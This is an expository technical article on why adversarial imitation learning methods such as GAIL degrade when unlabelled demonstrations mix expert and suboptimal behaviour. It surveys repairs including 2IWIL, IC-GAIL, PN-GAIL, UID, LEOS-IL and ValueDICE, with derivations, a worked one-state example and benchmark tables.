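# Why adversarial imitation methods degrade when unlabelled demonstration data mixes expert and suboptimal behaviour

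## Learning from recordings of mixed quality

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of a person or machine performing it. Engineers use it for robot arms, simulated walking bodies, self-driving cars and other problems where showing the right behaviour is easier than writing a formula that scores it. The recordings often vary in quality. Several operators of different skill may have steered the same robot, or a log may hold every attempt by a half-trained controller without labels showing which ones went well. Adversarial imitation methods train a classifier to tell expert behaviour from other behaviour, then use its outputs to train the learner. Mixed recordings can corrupt those outputs or the target behaviour that the learner is trained to match.

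### States, actions, policies and returns

Time in these problems runs in steps. At each step the learner observes a state $s$ (for a walking robot, its joint angles and speeds) and chooses an action $a$ (the forces its motors apply), and the environment moves on to a next state. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run, and a demonstration is a trajectory that someone supplies as an example to copy. A reward $r(s,a)$ scores a single step. The return is the sum of rewards over a run, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1, so the expected return of a policy is

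$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Reinforcement learning uses rewards as feedback to search for a policy with a high return. An imitation learner receives no rewards, so it relies on demonstrations and assumes that whoever made them earned a high return.

### Behaviour cloning and its compounding errors

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning (BC), which is supervised learning with the state as input and the recorded action as the label. Training maximises the sum of $\log \pi(a\mid s)$ over all recorded pairs. The method is old but still in use. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trace today's generalist robot policies to cloning on large sets of human demonstrations.

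The well-known weakness of behavioural cloning is that errors compound. The training data cover only the states that the demonstrator reached, so one small mistake can take the learner to a state that no demonstration covers, where it must guess and may drift further off. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this as an inability to get back on track. In a task of 1,000 steps worth one point each, a cloned policy that errs with probability 0.001 per step loses about 1 point per run on average if it recovers at once from every error, but about 368 if the first error ruins the rest of the run.

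In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) write the standard bound on the lost return as proportional to $R \cdot H$ times the average error per step, where $H$ is the number of steps and $R$ the largest possible total reward. With up to one point per step, $R=H$, and the bound grows with the square of the task's length. They show that this is too pessimistic for a common case: if the expert is deterministic, the same policy is used at every time step, and training uses the logarithmic loss above, the lost return grows only linearly with $H$. In their experiments on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, it did not grow with $H$ once they had normalised the reward. Continuous actions remain difficult in theory. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites work showing that log-loss cloning cannot, in general, imitate a deterministic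 expert when the dynamics are also deterministic. That result concerns hard cases, which evidently do not include Walker2d.

All of these bounds shrink as the number of expert demonstrations grows, but these demonstrations are expensive, so it is tempting to add cheaper recordings. Li, Xu and colleagues study this setting in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, using a few expert trajectories and a supplementary set from worse policies. They find that cloning the combined data can do worse than cloning the expert set alone, because plain cloning gives a bad recorded action as much weight as a good one.

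### Occupancy, and learning from fixed data

Cloning compares actions, state by state. Most adversarial methods compare something larger, the occupancy: the long-run distribution of state-action pairs that a policy visits. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, the paper that introduced the method called GAIL, define it as

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid \pi).$$

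(Multiplying the occupancy by $1-\gamma$ makes it sum to one.) The expected return is $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. A learner whose occupancy equals the expert's therefore earns the expert's return under any reward function, so the reward function doesn't need to be known. Each occupancy also belongs to exactly one policy, which can be recovered by dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by its total over actions in the same state. The practical advantage over cloning is that comparing occupancies reveals drift. A policy that enters states the expert never visits has the wrong occupancy, even if the expert's recordings don't show what to do there.

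Measuring a policy's occupancy normally requires running the policy. This may be too slow or dangerous on a physical robot or in a hospital ward, leaving only a fixed log to learn from. Offline reinforcement learning uses such a log, a set of transitions that each contain a state, an action, the next state and a reward, without further access to the environment. Its algorithms typically estimate a value, the expected return after taking a given action in a given state. However, an improved policy may choose actions that are not in the log, and nothing in the log can correct a wrong value for them. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) note in *D4RL* that standard algorithms can produce diverging value estimates even on an expert's trajectories. A common remedy is to keep the policy close to the logged behaviour, but this is questionable when some of that behaviour is suboptimal.

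Offline imitation has the same fixed log minus the rewards.

### What a discriminator computes

A discriminator is a classifier that estimates the probability that a sample came from source $p$ rather than source $q$. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced its adversarial use, in which a generator produces artificial images, a discriminator learns to separate them from real ones, and each trains against the other. GAIL replaces the generator with a policy.

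Training chooses the discriminator $D$ to maximise $\mathbb{E}_p[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_q[\log(1-D(x))]$. The best possible $D$ has a closed form, and the proof is one line of calculus. A particular sample $x$ contributes $p(x)\log D(x)+q(x)\log(1-D(x))$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives $p(x)/D(x)=q(x)/(1-D(x))$, and therefore

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

A sample equally common in both sources scores 0.5. One that is nine times as common in $p$ as in $q$ scores 0.9, and one that never occurs in $q$ scores 1. Rearranging gives $D^*/(1-D^*)=p/q$, the density ratio, which is how many times as common the sample is in $p$ as in $q$. This is useful because nobody can write down the density of a walking robot's state-action pairs, but a classifier trained on samples from two such distributions can estimate the ratio of their densities.

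The formula holds when both sources carry equal weight in training and when data and model capacity are unlimited. A small expert set strains the second condition, because a large network can memorise it and output 1 on those examples and 0 on everything else. Even with unlimited data, the formula depends only on $p$ and $q$ and does not measure quality. A high score means that an example is common in the first source and rare in the second, and whether that makes it good depends entirely on how people chose the data for each source.

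### How the bad recordings get in

In the plainest arrangement there is a single pool of recordings, everyone calls it expert data, and part of it is bad. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, model the data from demonstrator $i$ as

$$\rho_i(s,a)=\alpha_i\,\rho^{*}(s,a)+(1-\alpha_i)\,\rho^{\text{sub}}(s,a),$$

where $\rho^{*}$ is the occupancy of the optimal policy, $\rho^{\text{sub}}$ that of a suboptimal one, and $\alpha_i$ the demonstrator's unknown level of expertise. A method that mistakes $\rho_i$ for the expert's occupancy has a contaminated target: it treats suboptimal demonstrations as expert and trains the policy to reproduce them. Better optimisation is no help here, because a learner that matches the target perfectly also matches the bad share perfectly. Of the eight earlier methods in Pan and colleagues' comparison, five, behaviour cloning and GAIL among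 them, need optimal data to dominate the pool.

The mixture formula is a simplification because it treats every demonstrator as a mix of the same good behaviour and the same bad behaviour, in different proportions. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) points out that a single trajectory may contain good decisions in some phases and poor ones in others, so a weight on the whole trajectory can still let the poor decisions influence the learner.

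Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, built a dataset that shows fairly directly how contamination affects performance in practice. Six people steered a simulated robot arm, two of them experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. On a task that involves fitting a square nut over a rod, plain cloning succeeded 58.7% of the time when trained on the experienced pair's 100 demonstrations, but only 46.7% when the inexperienced pair's 100 were added. The same addition raised the success rate of a recurrent policy, one with a memory of earlier observations, from 66.0% to 73.3%. On an easier task, moving a can between bins, adding the adequate pair's recordings raised plain cloning's success rate from 83.3% to 90.7%. Imperfect recordings add coverage of the task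 as well as mistakes, and which effect is larger depends on the task, the policy and how imperfect the recordings are.

Another arrangement combines a small, clean expert set with a large unlabelled set of unknown quality. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) allows the unlabelled set to contain failed attempts, behaviour from other tasks and some successes. The obvious approach is to train a discriminator with expert pairs as positives and unlabelled pairs as negatives. Any expert behaviour in the unlabelled set then becomes a false negative, which the discriminator is trained to mark as non-expert. In the extreme case that Li and colleagues work out, a classifier that treats every state-action pair separately gives a score of exactly 0 to any good pair that appears only in the unlabelled set, and so discards the data that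 the larger set was supposed to supply.

The size of this problem depends on the expert fraction $\eta$, the share of the unlabelled set that is expert behaviour. In current experiments it is often small. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) lists locomotion sets that combine a million random or mediocre transitions with either 200 or 30 expert trajectories of 1,000 steps, giving expert fractions of about 17% and 3%. Even when a clean expert set is available, a method lets suboptimal behaviour back into the target if it clones both sets together or holds the policy close to the unlabelled one.

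A target is contaminated when it includes suboptimal behaviour as expert, and a false negative is expert behaviour treated as a negative example. Correcting one error can cause the other. Moving all doubtful recordings from the expert set to the negatives cleans up the target, but any that did show expert behaviour become false negatives.

Finally, the data may come in sets graded by quality. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *SPRINQL*, give the example of medical treatment records from specialists, experienced general practitioners and less experienced ones. They assume that the order of the sets by expected reward is known, give higher sets larger weights, and match the weighted blend. Grades remove much of the guesswork, but both errors remain in weaker form. The blend still contains the lower grades, in amounts that someone had to choose, and because each grade applies to a whole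 set, a novice's good actions are graded the same as their bad ones. The grades must also be assigned in the first place, and *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) belongs to a line of research devoted to ranking demonstrations by quality.

### How benchmarks produce mixed data

To test a method on mixed data, researchers need to know the mixture. They usually start from recordings that include the true rewards or come from policies of known strength. They set aside some of the best trajectories as the expert set, leave other good ones among the bad, and then delete the rewards. Żołna and colleagues do this, as do Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*; both papers state that they use the true rewards only to make the split. The procedure is reasonable, but it makes the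 methods look slightly better than they would in practice, because the experimenter, unlike someone with a real log, can use the true rewards to select a clean expert set and knows the exact expert fraction.

Much of the data comes from D4RL, which Fu and colleagues published for offline reinforcement learning. It pairs recorded datasets, typically of a million steps, with simulators in which researchers can run the trained policy. The most common tasks use three simulated bodies, Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs) and HalfCheetah. Each has a "random" dataset from an untrained policy and a "medium" one from a policy whose training stopped early. "Medium-replay" contains everything recorded on the way to medium performance, and "medium-expert" is an equal mixture of expert and suboptimal data. D4RL is still in use; *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral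 Foundation Models* (2026), for example, evaluates on the medium and medium-expert sets.

D4RL also supplies the usual yardstick, the normalised return:

$$100\times\frac{\text{return}-\text{random return}}{\text{expert return}-\text{random return}}.$$

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and the reference expert scores 100. If random behaviour earned 20 points and the expert 3,020, a policy earning 1,520 would score 50. Scores can fall below 0, because a learner can do worse than random, and can exceed 100, because the reference expert for the three bodies is itself a trained policy that a learner can beat.

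In early experiments on D4RL, Fu and colleagues found that the algorithms of the time did roughly as well on medium-expert data, half of which was expert, as on medium data alone, except on Hopper. Extracting the good half of the mixture was hard even though these algorithms had access to the true rewards, so the discriminator does not cause every failure of an imitation method on mixed data.

Success on machine-generated mixtures may also not carry over to human recordings. Mandlekar and colleagues tested BCQ, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, on both kinds of data. On machine-generated recordings of a cube-lifting task, BCQ succeeded 91.3% of the time, compared with 65.3% for plain cloning. On recordings of a square-nut task from all six human operators, it succeeded 14.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for cloning. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but BCQ also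 trailed cloning on human recordings of cube-lifting when both worked from camera images.

The term "reward-free" is used in two senses. In the strict sense, a reward-free method uses neither the true reward nor a learned reward, meaning a separate score fitted to data and then maximised by reinforcement learning. Foster and colleagues use the term more loosely, for trajectories recorded without reward labels. Almost all imitation learning is reward-free in this looser sense, including methods that consist mostly of fitting a reward model, so only the strict sense distinguishes one imitation method from another.

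### A running example

A problem with one state and two actions shows what each objective does with mixed data. The right action, A, has reward 1, and the wrong action, B, has reward 0. The expert picks A with probability 0.9, and a poor policy picks it with probability 0.2. The expert supplies a fraction $\eta=0.3$ of the unlabelled set and the poor policy supplies the rest, so A makes up $0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.2=0.41$ of the set.

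| Source of the recordings | Share of A | Share of B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert policy | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Poor policy | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Unlabelled set (30% expert) | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Li and colleagues use a more extreme version in one of their proofs, with an expert who always chooses well and a second policy that always chooses badly. The less extreme numbers here make it easier to distinguish expert behaviour from right actions. Out of 100 unlabelled recordings, 30 come from the expert, and 3 of those show the wrong action. The other 70 come from the poor policy, and 14 of those show the right one. Because there is only one state, the policy cannot drift into others, so errors cannot compound, and occupancy reduces to the two action probabilities. Given unlimited samples and exact optimisation, any departure from the expert's 0.9 probability of choosing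 the right action must come from the objective.

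## GAIL: matching demonstrations that are partly bad

### The objective and the training loop

GAIL grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour and then trains a policy on it. The search is slow because many of its algorithms run a full round of reinforcement learning for every candidate reward. Ho and Ermon proved that if the reward function can take any form, the two stages together produce the policy whose occupancy equals the expert's. Exact equality is a poor goal in practice because a finite set of recordings leaves most state-action pairs with a count of zero, and the learner would have to avoid them all. GAIL instead minimises a smoother measure of the distance between the two occupancies and estimates that distance with a discriminator.

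Let $D$ be high on demonstrations and low on the learner's own behaviour (Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention). The objective is then

$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\text{demo}}}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi).$$

$H(\pi)$ measures how random the policy is, and $\lambda$ is its weight in the objective. Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero on every task but one. For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is $\rho_{\text{demo}}/(\rho_{\text{demo}}+\rho_\pi)$. Substituting it into the objective gives, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, which is zero only when they are equal.

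Training alternates between the two players:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Adjust the discriminator to raise its output on demonstration pairs and lower it on the newly recorded ones.
3. Give each new pair the reward $-\log(1-D(s,a))$ and improve the policy by one step of reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon use an algorithm called TRPO, which limits how far the policy can move in one update, because the reward estimates are noisy.
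4. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

GAIL works well with clean demonstrations. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size Ho and Ermon tried, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. But GAIL tries to match whatever the user supplies as $\rho_{\text{demo}}$, including any suboptimal behaviour.

### A perfect match earns the average return

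Suppose a share $\eta$ of the demonstrations comes from an expert and the rest from a poor policy. One might hope that no single policy could reproduce such a mixture, so that the learner would have to settle on the good part or the bad part. In fact, one always can. An occupancy is valid if it is nowhere negative and if the flow out of every state equals the flow in:

$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a}P(s\mid s',a)\,\rho(s',a),$$

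where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ describes how the environment moves. These conditions are linear, so a weighted average of two valid occupancies is also valid. As each valid occupancy belongs to exactly one policy, some policy has the occupancy $\eta\rho_E+(1-\eta)\rho_{\text{poor}}$. In each state it mixes the expert's actions with the poor policy's, in proportion to how often each of them visits that state. The return is linear in occupancy too, so this policy earns

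$$J=\eta\,J(\pi_E)+(1-\eta)\,J(\pi_{\text{poor}}).$$

A learner that solves GAIL's problem perfectly therefore earns the average of the good and bad returns. Adding recordings in the same proportions only makes the estimate of the mixture more precise. (Cloning on pooled data has a similar limit, for which Li and colleagues prove a bound.)

In the running example, the unlabelled set serves as the demonstrations and the target is 41% A. The discriminator's best response, and the rewards that follow from it, depend on how often the learner already picks A:

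| Learner's share of A | $D$ on A | $D$ on B | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 1.12 | 0.55 |
| 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 1.93 |

A learner that performs as badly as the poor policy gets useful feedback, because A earns more reward than the wrong action. But in the last row, a learner that already behaves exactly like the expert earns five times as much for the wrong action as for A, and training reduces how often it chooses A to 41%.

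### Confidence scores on some of the demonstrations

If someone could say how likely each recorded pair is to have come from the expert, simple reweighting would clean the target. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, define the confidence $c(s,a)$ as the probability that a pair came from the optimal policy, given the pair itself. Bayes' rule then gives

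$$\rho_E(s,a)=\frac{c(s,a)}{\eta}\,\rho_{\text{demo}}(s,a),$$

so multiplying each demonstration's term in GAIL's objective by $c/\eta$ restores the expert as the target. In the running example, 27 of the 41 recordings of A came from the expert, which makes the confidence of A 0.66, and 3 of the 59 recordings of B did, which makes it 0.05. The weights are about 2.2 and 0.17, and the reweighted share of A is $0.41\times2.2\approx0.9$, as it should be.

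Labels cost money, so Wu and colleagues assume that only a small part of the data has them. Their first method, two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL), trains a classifier to predict the missing confidences and then runs the weighted GAIL. When training the classifier, each labelled pair counts as a positive with weight $c$ and as a negative with weight $1-c$, and the unlabelled pairs reduce the noise in the estimate. Any error in the predicted confidences carries over into the weights.

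Their second method, IC-GAIL, mixes non-expert data into the learner's data to match the demonstrations, without a separate prediction step. The discriminator compares the demonstrations, $\eta\rho_E+(1-\eta)\rho_{\text{non}}$, with a blend, $\eta\rho_\pi+(1-\eta)\rho_{\text{non}}$, in which the non-expert part comes from the labelled pairs weighted by $1-c$. The two distributions are the same only when the learner matches the expert. When $\eta$ is small, the learner makes up so little of its own blend that its reward hardly changes with its behaviour, and training is very slow. Wu and colleagues therefore raise the learner's share of the blend to 0.7 in their experiments, which biases the target. In the running example, the learner would have to satisfy $0.7q+0.3\times0.2=0.41$, where $q$ is its probability of choosing A. This gives $q=0.5$, which is much closer to plain GAIL's 0.41 than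 to the expert's 0.9.

The bias did less damage in practice than this arithmetic suggests. Wu and colleagues took a third of their data from an optimal policy and the rest, in equal amounts, from two half-trained ones, then gave confidences to 20% of the pairs. Both methods clearly beat plain GAIL on the same demonstrations, and IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy on four tasks. Both improved less on Walker2d, where the labelled pairs seem to have carried too little information. Adding random noise to the confidences on Ant, a simulated four-legged body, did little harm. However, the confidences came from a classifier trained beforehand on the demonstrations, not from people. Wu and colleagues argue that judging is easier than performing, so basketball fans could grade play they couldn't produce themselves. That seems right for grades of quality, but the formula requires the probability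 that a pair came from the optimal policy, which a spectator may not be able to estimate.

### PN-GAIL and the weight of frequent behaviour

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) object in *PN-GAIL* that 2IWIL favours whatever is frequent in the imperfect data. In their example, a state has two actions, a poor one with confidence 0.2 and a good one with 0.8, and the poor one appears five times as often in the demonstrations. The poor action's total weight in the discriminator's training is then $5\times0.2=1.0$, against 0.8 for the good action. The discriminator therefore treats the poor action as more expert-like, and a learner that matches the weighted data picks the good one only 44% of the time.

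Whether this is a flaw depends on what the confidences mean. If they are true probabilities that an action came from the expert, 2IWIL is right. An action that is five times as common as the other and has a 20% chance of coming from the expert does make up more of the expert's behaviour, and by Bayes' rule the frequencies cancel correctly. If the confidences are grades of quality, the objection holds, because a bad action gains weight just by being frequent. Liu and colleagues use grades in their Pendulum task, where the confidences are rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Human annotators would probably supply grades too, so the objection matters in practice even though it does not refute 2IWIL's derivation.

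PN-GAIL, short for positive-negative GAIL, uses each demonstration as a negative example as well as a positive one:

$$\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log(1-D)]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\text{demo}}}[\,c\log D+(1-c)\log(1-D)\,].$$

This caps the reward for a pair at $-\log(1-c)$ under PN-GAIL, whereas under 2IWIL it can grow without limit if the pair is common in the demonstrations and rare in the learner's behaviour. The cap is 0.22 for the poor action in the example and 1.61 for the good one. Solving the one-state problem with these numbers gives a learner that picks the good action 72% of the time instead of 44%.

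The expert's policy is no longer the exact optimum of the new objective. Liu and colleagues show that the objective pulls the learner towards the demonstrations as a whole and pushes it away from their non-optimal part. These two effects need not balance at the expert's policy. In the running example, with exact confidences, the best policy under PN-GAIL's objective always chooses A. This policy beats the expert, whose choices of B are mistakes. But if an expert had good reasons to vary its actions, the learner would lose that variety.

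PN-GAIL did best on all six tasks tested. The gap was clearest on Pendulum, where the data had one optimal pair for every four from a half-trained policy and the other methods failed. On Ant, with a ratio of one to ten, PN-GAIL averaged 2,960 against 4,272 for the optimal policy, while the other GAIL variants scored close to plain GAIL. The Pendulum and Ant datasets both used rescaled rewards as confidences, the case in which 2IWIL should fail. Part of the improvement comes from a better classifier for the missing confidences, which cut the average error on Ant from 0.21 to 0.06.

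### Repairs that need no labels

Other fixes try to identify the good demonstrations from the training process itself, without confidence labels. Each needs an assumption to replace the labels.

Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, start from the observation that an untrained learner behaves badly and so resembles the bad demonstrations. Their method, UID, treats the demonstrations as unlabelled and uses the learner's own behaviour as the known reference class, an idea it takes from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier from one known class and one mixed set. It assumes that a share $\alpha$ of the demonstrations looks like the current learner, subtracts that share, and trains the discriminator to score what remains as positive:

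$$\rho_{\text{rest}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{demo}}-\alpha\rho_\pi}{1-\alpha}.$$

In the running example, suppose $\alpha=0.7$ and the learner behaves exactly like the poor policy. The subtraction leaves $0.41-0.14=0.27$ for A and $0.59-0.56=0.03$ for B, the same 90% to 10% split as the expert's. While the learner behaves this way, UID's target matches the expert's behaviour without any labels.

The target then changes as the learner improves, because the subtraction removes more and more good behaviour. Wang and colleagues prove that training converges only when the learner matches the whole mixture, which is 41% A again. They present this as a curriculum in which the learner imitates the best data first and gradually covers the rest. For someone who wants the expert's return, full convergence would erase the early advantage. Their measurements fit the theory, since UID's discriminator became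 less accurate at recognising the optimal demonstrations as training went on.

Training that stops before equilibrium can still keep some of the benefit. In tests on three simulated bodies, each with two kinds of bad data, UID beat GAIL with a $p$-value below 0.05 in four of the six comparisons. It also did best of five methods on a nut-fitting task with ten human demonstrations, three of which Wang and colleagues counted as optimal. The setting $\alpha=0.7$ usually worked best.

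WGAIL weights each demonstration by a confidence that it computes from the discriminator and the current policy. In Wang and colleagues' theory, the ideal weight grows exponentially with an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Computing this weight requires a near-optimal discriminator, but the discriminator has to be trained on contaminated data. In their comparison on Ant, WGAIL was the best method when half of the demonstrations were optimal, but did about as well as plain GAIL when fewer than a quarter were.

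Robust imitation learning (RIL) relies on pseudo-labels, which are a classifier's guesses treated as true labels during training. It trains two classifiers that supply labels to each other, which slows the build-up of overconfident mistakes. As Pan and colleagues describe it, RIL assumes that most demonstrations are good. If most are bad, the first guesses tend to be wrong, and later rounds of training reinforce the mistakes.

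### A direct comparison of good and mixed data

Pan and colleagues compare several of these methods on data whose exact composition is known. They trained a policy on the true reward and saved an early and a late checkpoint. The early and late checkpoints returned 1,266 and 6,766 on Ant, 4,030 and 15,948 on HalfCheetah, 42 and 340 on Swimmer (a jointed swimming body), and 554 and 5,639 on Walker2d. Six artificial demonstrators each supplied 5,000 state-action pairs drawn from both checkpoints. In the general test, the late checkpoint's share ranged from 10% for the weakest demonstrator to 90% for the strongest, with an average of 50%. In the low-expertise test, it ranged from 5% to 15%, with an average of 10%. The bad data therefore come from a policy whose behaviour is systematic, which makes them harder to filter out than random noise.

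The most direct test of the effect of contamination compares GAIL trained on all the pairs with GAIL trained only on pairs from the late checkpoint. The second version is an oracle, because nobody with a real log could select those pairs. The table gives average returns. Its first column of numbers shows the average of the two checkpoints' returns, weighted by their shares of the data.

| Share of good data and task | Weighted average of demonstrators | GAIL, good pairs only | GAIL, all pairs | BC | ILEED | RIL | WGAIL | LEOS-IL |
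|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half: Ant | 4,016 | 5,660 | 1,387 | 1,342 | 1,428 | 102 | 1,744 | 6,085 |
| Half: HalfCheetah | 9,989 | 9,278 | 3,036 | 2,318 | 1,526 | 1,632 | 4,336 | 8,751 |
| Half: Swimmer | 191 | 294 | 77 | 21 | 17 | 29 | 116 | 305 |
| Half: Walker2d | 3,097 | 3,703 | 949 | 308 | 440 | 1,187 | 665 | 3,959 |
| Tenth: Ant | 1,816 | 5,542 | 1,440 | 1,473 | 1,377 | 2 | 972 | 5,932 |
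| Tenth: HalfCheetah | 5,222 | 9,194 | 3,163 | 3,754 | 3,768 | 964 | 3,976 | 7,335 |
| Tenth: Swimmer | 71 | 244 | 37 | 28 | 34 | 45 | 49 | 195 |
| Tenth: Walker2d | 1,063 | 3,533 | 738 | 437 | 605 | 1,140 | 704 | 2,962 |

On Ant in the low-expertise test, GAIL scored 5,542 with 3,000 good pairs and 1,440 when the data also included 27,000 mostly mediocre pairs, so a shortage of good data clearly did not cause the drop.

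GAIL on all pairs also scored below the weighted average in all eight rows, so it did worse than the averaging argument predicts for a perfect match. On Ant it scored about the same whether half or a tenth of the data was good, and both scores were close to the early checkpoint's 1,266. Contamination does not explain all of the shortfall, since even the oracle reached only 9,278 on HalfCheetah, where the late checkpoint returned 15,948. The form of the policy is probably another cause. To match the data perfectly, the learner would have to switch between two distinct ways of moving, but standard continuous-control policies output a single bell-shaped distribution over actions, and a blend of two gaits may be worse than either. This would fit the cloning scores on HalfCheetah, which were higher when a tenth of the data was good (3,754) than when half was (2,318), presumably because the more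 uniform set is easier to copy. Pan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and attribute GAIL's scores to its treating every demonstration as optimal.

The other baselines mostly failed when their assumptions did not hold. RIL assumes that most demonstrations are good, which was not true in either test, and it scored close to zero on Ant. WGAIL beat plain GAIL on three of the four tasks in the general test but on only two in the low-expertise test. ILEED is an offline method that estimates each demonstrator's skill while fitting a policy. It models bad behaviour as random, but the early checkpoint's behaviour is not random. The scores of ILEED and cloning also depend heavily on when training stops. On Swimmer in the general test, ILEED's best checkpoint returned 345 and its last five averaged 17, but finding the best one would require the true reward.

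### How LEOS-IL separates the two sources

Pan and colleagues' own method, LEOS-IL, uses the identity of the demonstrator who recorded each pair, which the other methods ignore. Suppose two demonstrators supply equal amounts of data, and one follows the good policy 90% of the time and the other 10%. A pair that only the good policy could have produced comes from the first demonstrator with probability 0.9, and a pair that only the bad policy could have produced does so with probability 0.1. A classifier that predicts the demonstrator can therefore be converted into one that predicts the source policy, provided the demonstrators differ in skill and their skill levels are known.

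The demonstrators' levels are unknown, so the first stage starts with random guesses. It then alternates between training the classifier with the current levels and resetting each demonstrator's level to the share of their pairs that score above 0.5. If all the levels collapse to nearly the same value, it starts again. The procedure sorts pairs into two groups but does not identify which group is the good one, so an expert checks a handful of pairs to determine this. Pan and colleagues used five pairs, and one worked about as well.

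The second stage runs the policy in the environment with $-\log(1-f)$ as the reward, where $f$ is the estimated probability that a pair is good. It keeps retraining the scorer, with the learner's new pairs as negatives and the highest-scoring demonstrations as positives, much as GAIL retrains its discriminator. Retraining matters most when all the demonstrators are weak. In the low-expertise test, 43% to 79% of the pairs that the first stage marked as good were good, depending on the task, compared with at least 88% after the second stage. Without freezing the set of positives at the right moment, the return on Ant in the general test fell from 6,085 to 2,130, because the learner had become good enough for the scorer to confuse its behaviour with the demonstrations.

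LEOS-IL scored highest among the methods without oracle knowledge in all eight rows, and in the general test it beat the oracle GAIL on three of four tasks. But the data suit it unusually well, because every demonstrator mixes the same two policies, exactly as in the method's model, and the first stage distinguished them with more than 99.9% accuracy in the general test.

The method also needs a good estimate of the expert fraction. Pan and colleagues set the share of demonstrations treated as positives to the true average, 0.5 or 0.1, which a user with a real log would not know. Guessing low is fairly safe. On Ant in the general test, the return was still 5,404 with a share of 0.1 instead of 0.5. Guessing high is unsafe because it puts bad pairs among the positives, which contaminates the target again. In the low-expertise test, raising the share from 0.1 to 0.15 cut the return from 5,932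 to 3,663, and raising it to 0.2 cut it to 1,757.

### What carries over to fixed data

GAIL and all the repairs above except ILEED run the learner's policy in the environment throughout training. Ho and Ermon found that GAIL needed about as many environment steps as reinforcement learning with the true reward. The learner cannot take these steps if it has only a fixed log.

The averaging argument applies unchanged to offline methods, because it depends on the target and not on how a learner reaches it. Any such method that perfectly matches the occupancy of a mixed set will earn the mixture's average return. 2IWIL's Bayes weights can also be used offline, since they change only how much each recorded pair counts. The same is true of LEOS-IL's first stage, which never runs a policy.

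An offline method cannot collect the learner's half of the discriminator's training data. UID requires the learner's current behaviour as its reference class, and PN-GAIL and the second stage of LEOS-IL require it as a source of negative examples. An offline method must instead estimate from the logged data which states the new policy would visit, or compare the demonstrations with something other than the learner.

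## ValueDICE: matching the expert from fixed data

ValueDICE (DICE stands for "distribution correction estimation") rewrites the objective so that it needs no fresh samples of the learner's behaviour. In *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019) express the distance between the learner's occupancy and the expert's using only expert transitions, starting states, and the actions the learner would choose in recorded states. They did not design the method for recordings of mixed quality, but several later methods that use such recordings build on its derivation.

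### An objective without samples from the policy

Let $d_\pi$ and $d_E$ be the occupancies of the learner and the expert, scaled to sum to one. ValueDICE minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_E)=\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)}\right],$$

which is zero only when the two are equal. Nobody can compute the ratio directly, because both densities are unknown. A formula due to Donsker and Varadhan replaces it with a search over functions $x(s,a)$:

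$$-D_{\text{KL}}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_E)=\min_x\;\log\mathbb{E}_{d_E}\big[e^{x(s,a)}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\big[x(s,a)\big].$$

The best $x$ is $\log(d_\pi/d_E)$, up to a constant. The first term is then $\log 1 = 0$, and the second is the divergence itself. The function $x$ acts as a discriminator, with high values on pairs that the learner visits too often and low values on pairs that it visits too rarely. In the running example, with a clean expert set and a policy that picks A 41% of the time, $x$ is $\log(0.41/0.9)=-0.79$ for A and $\log(0.59/0.1)=1.77$ for B, so the learner should shift from B to A.

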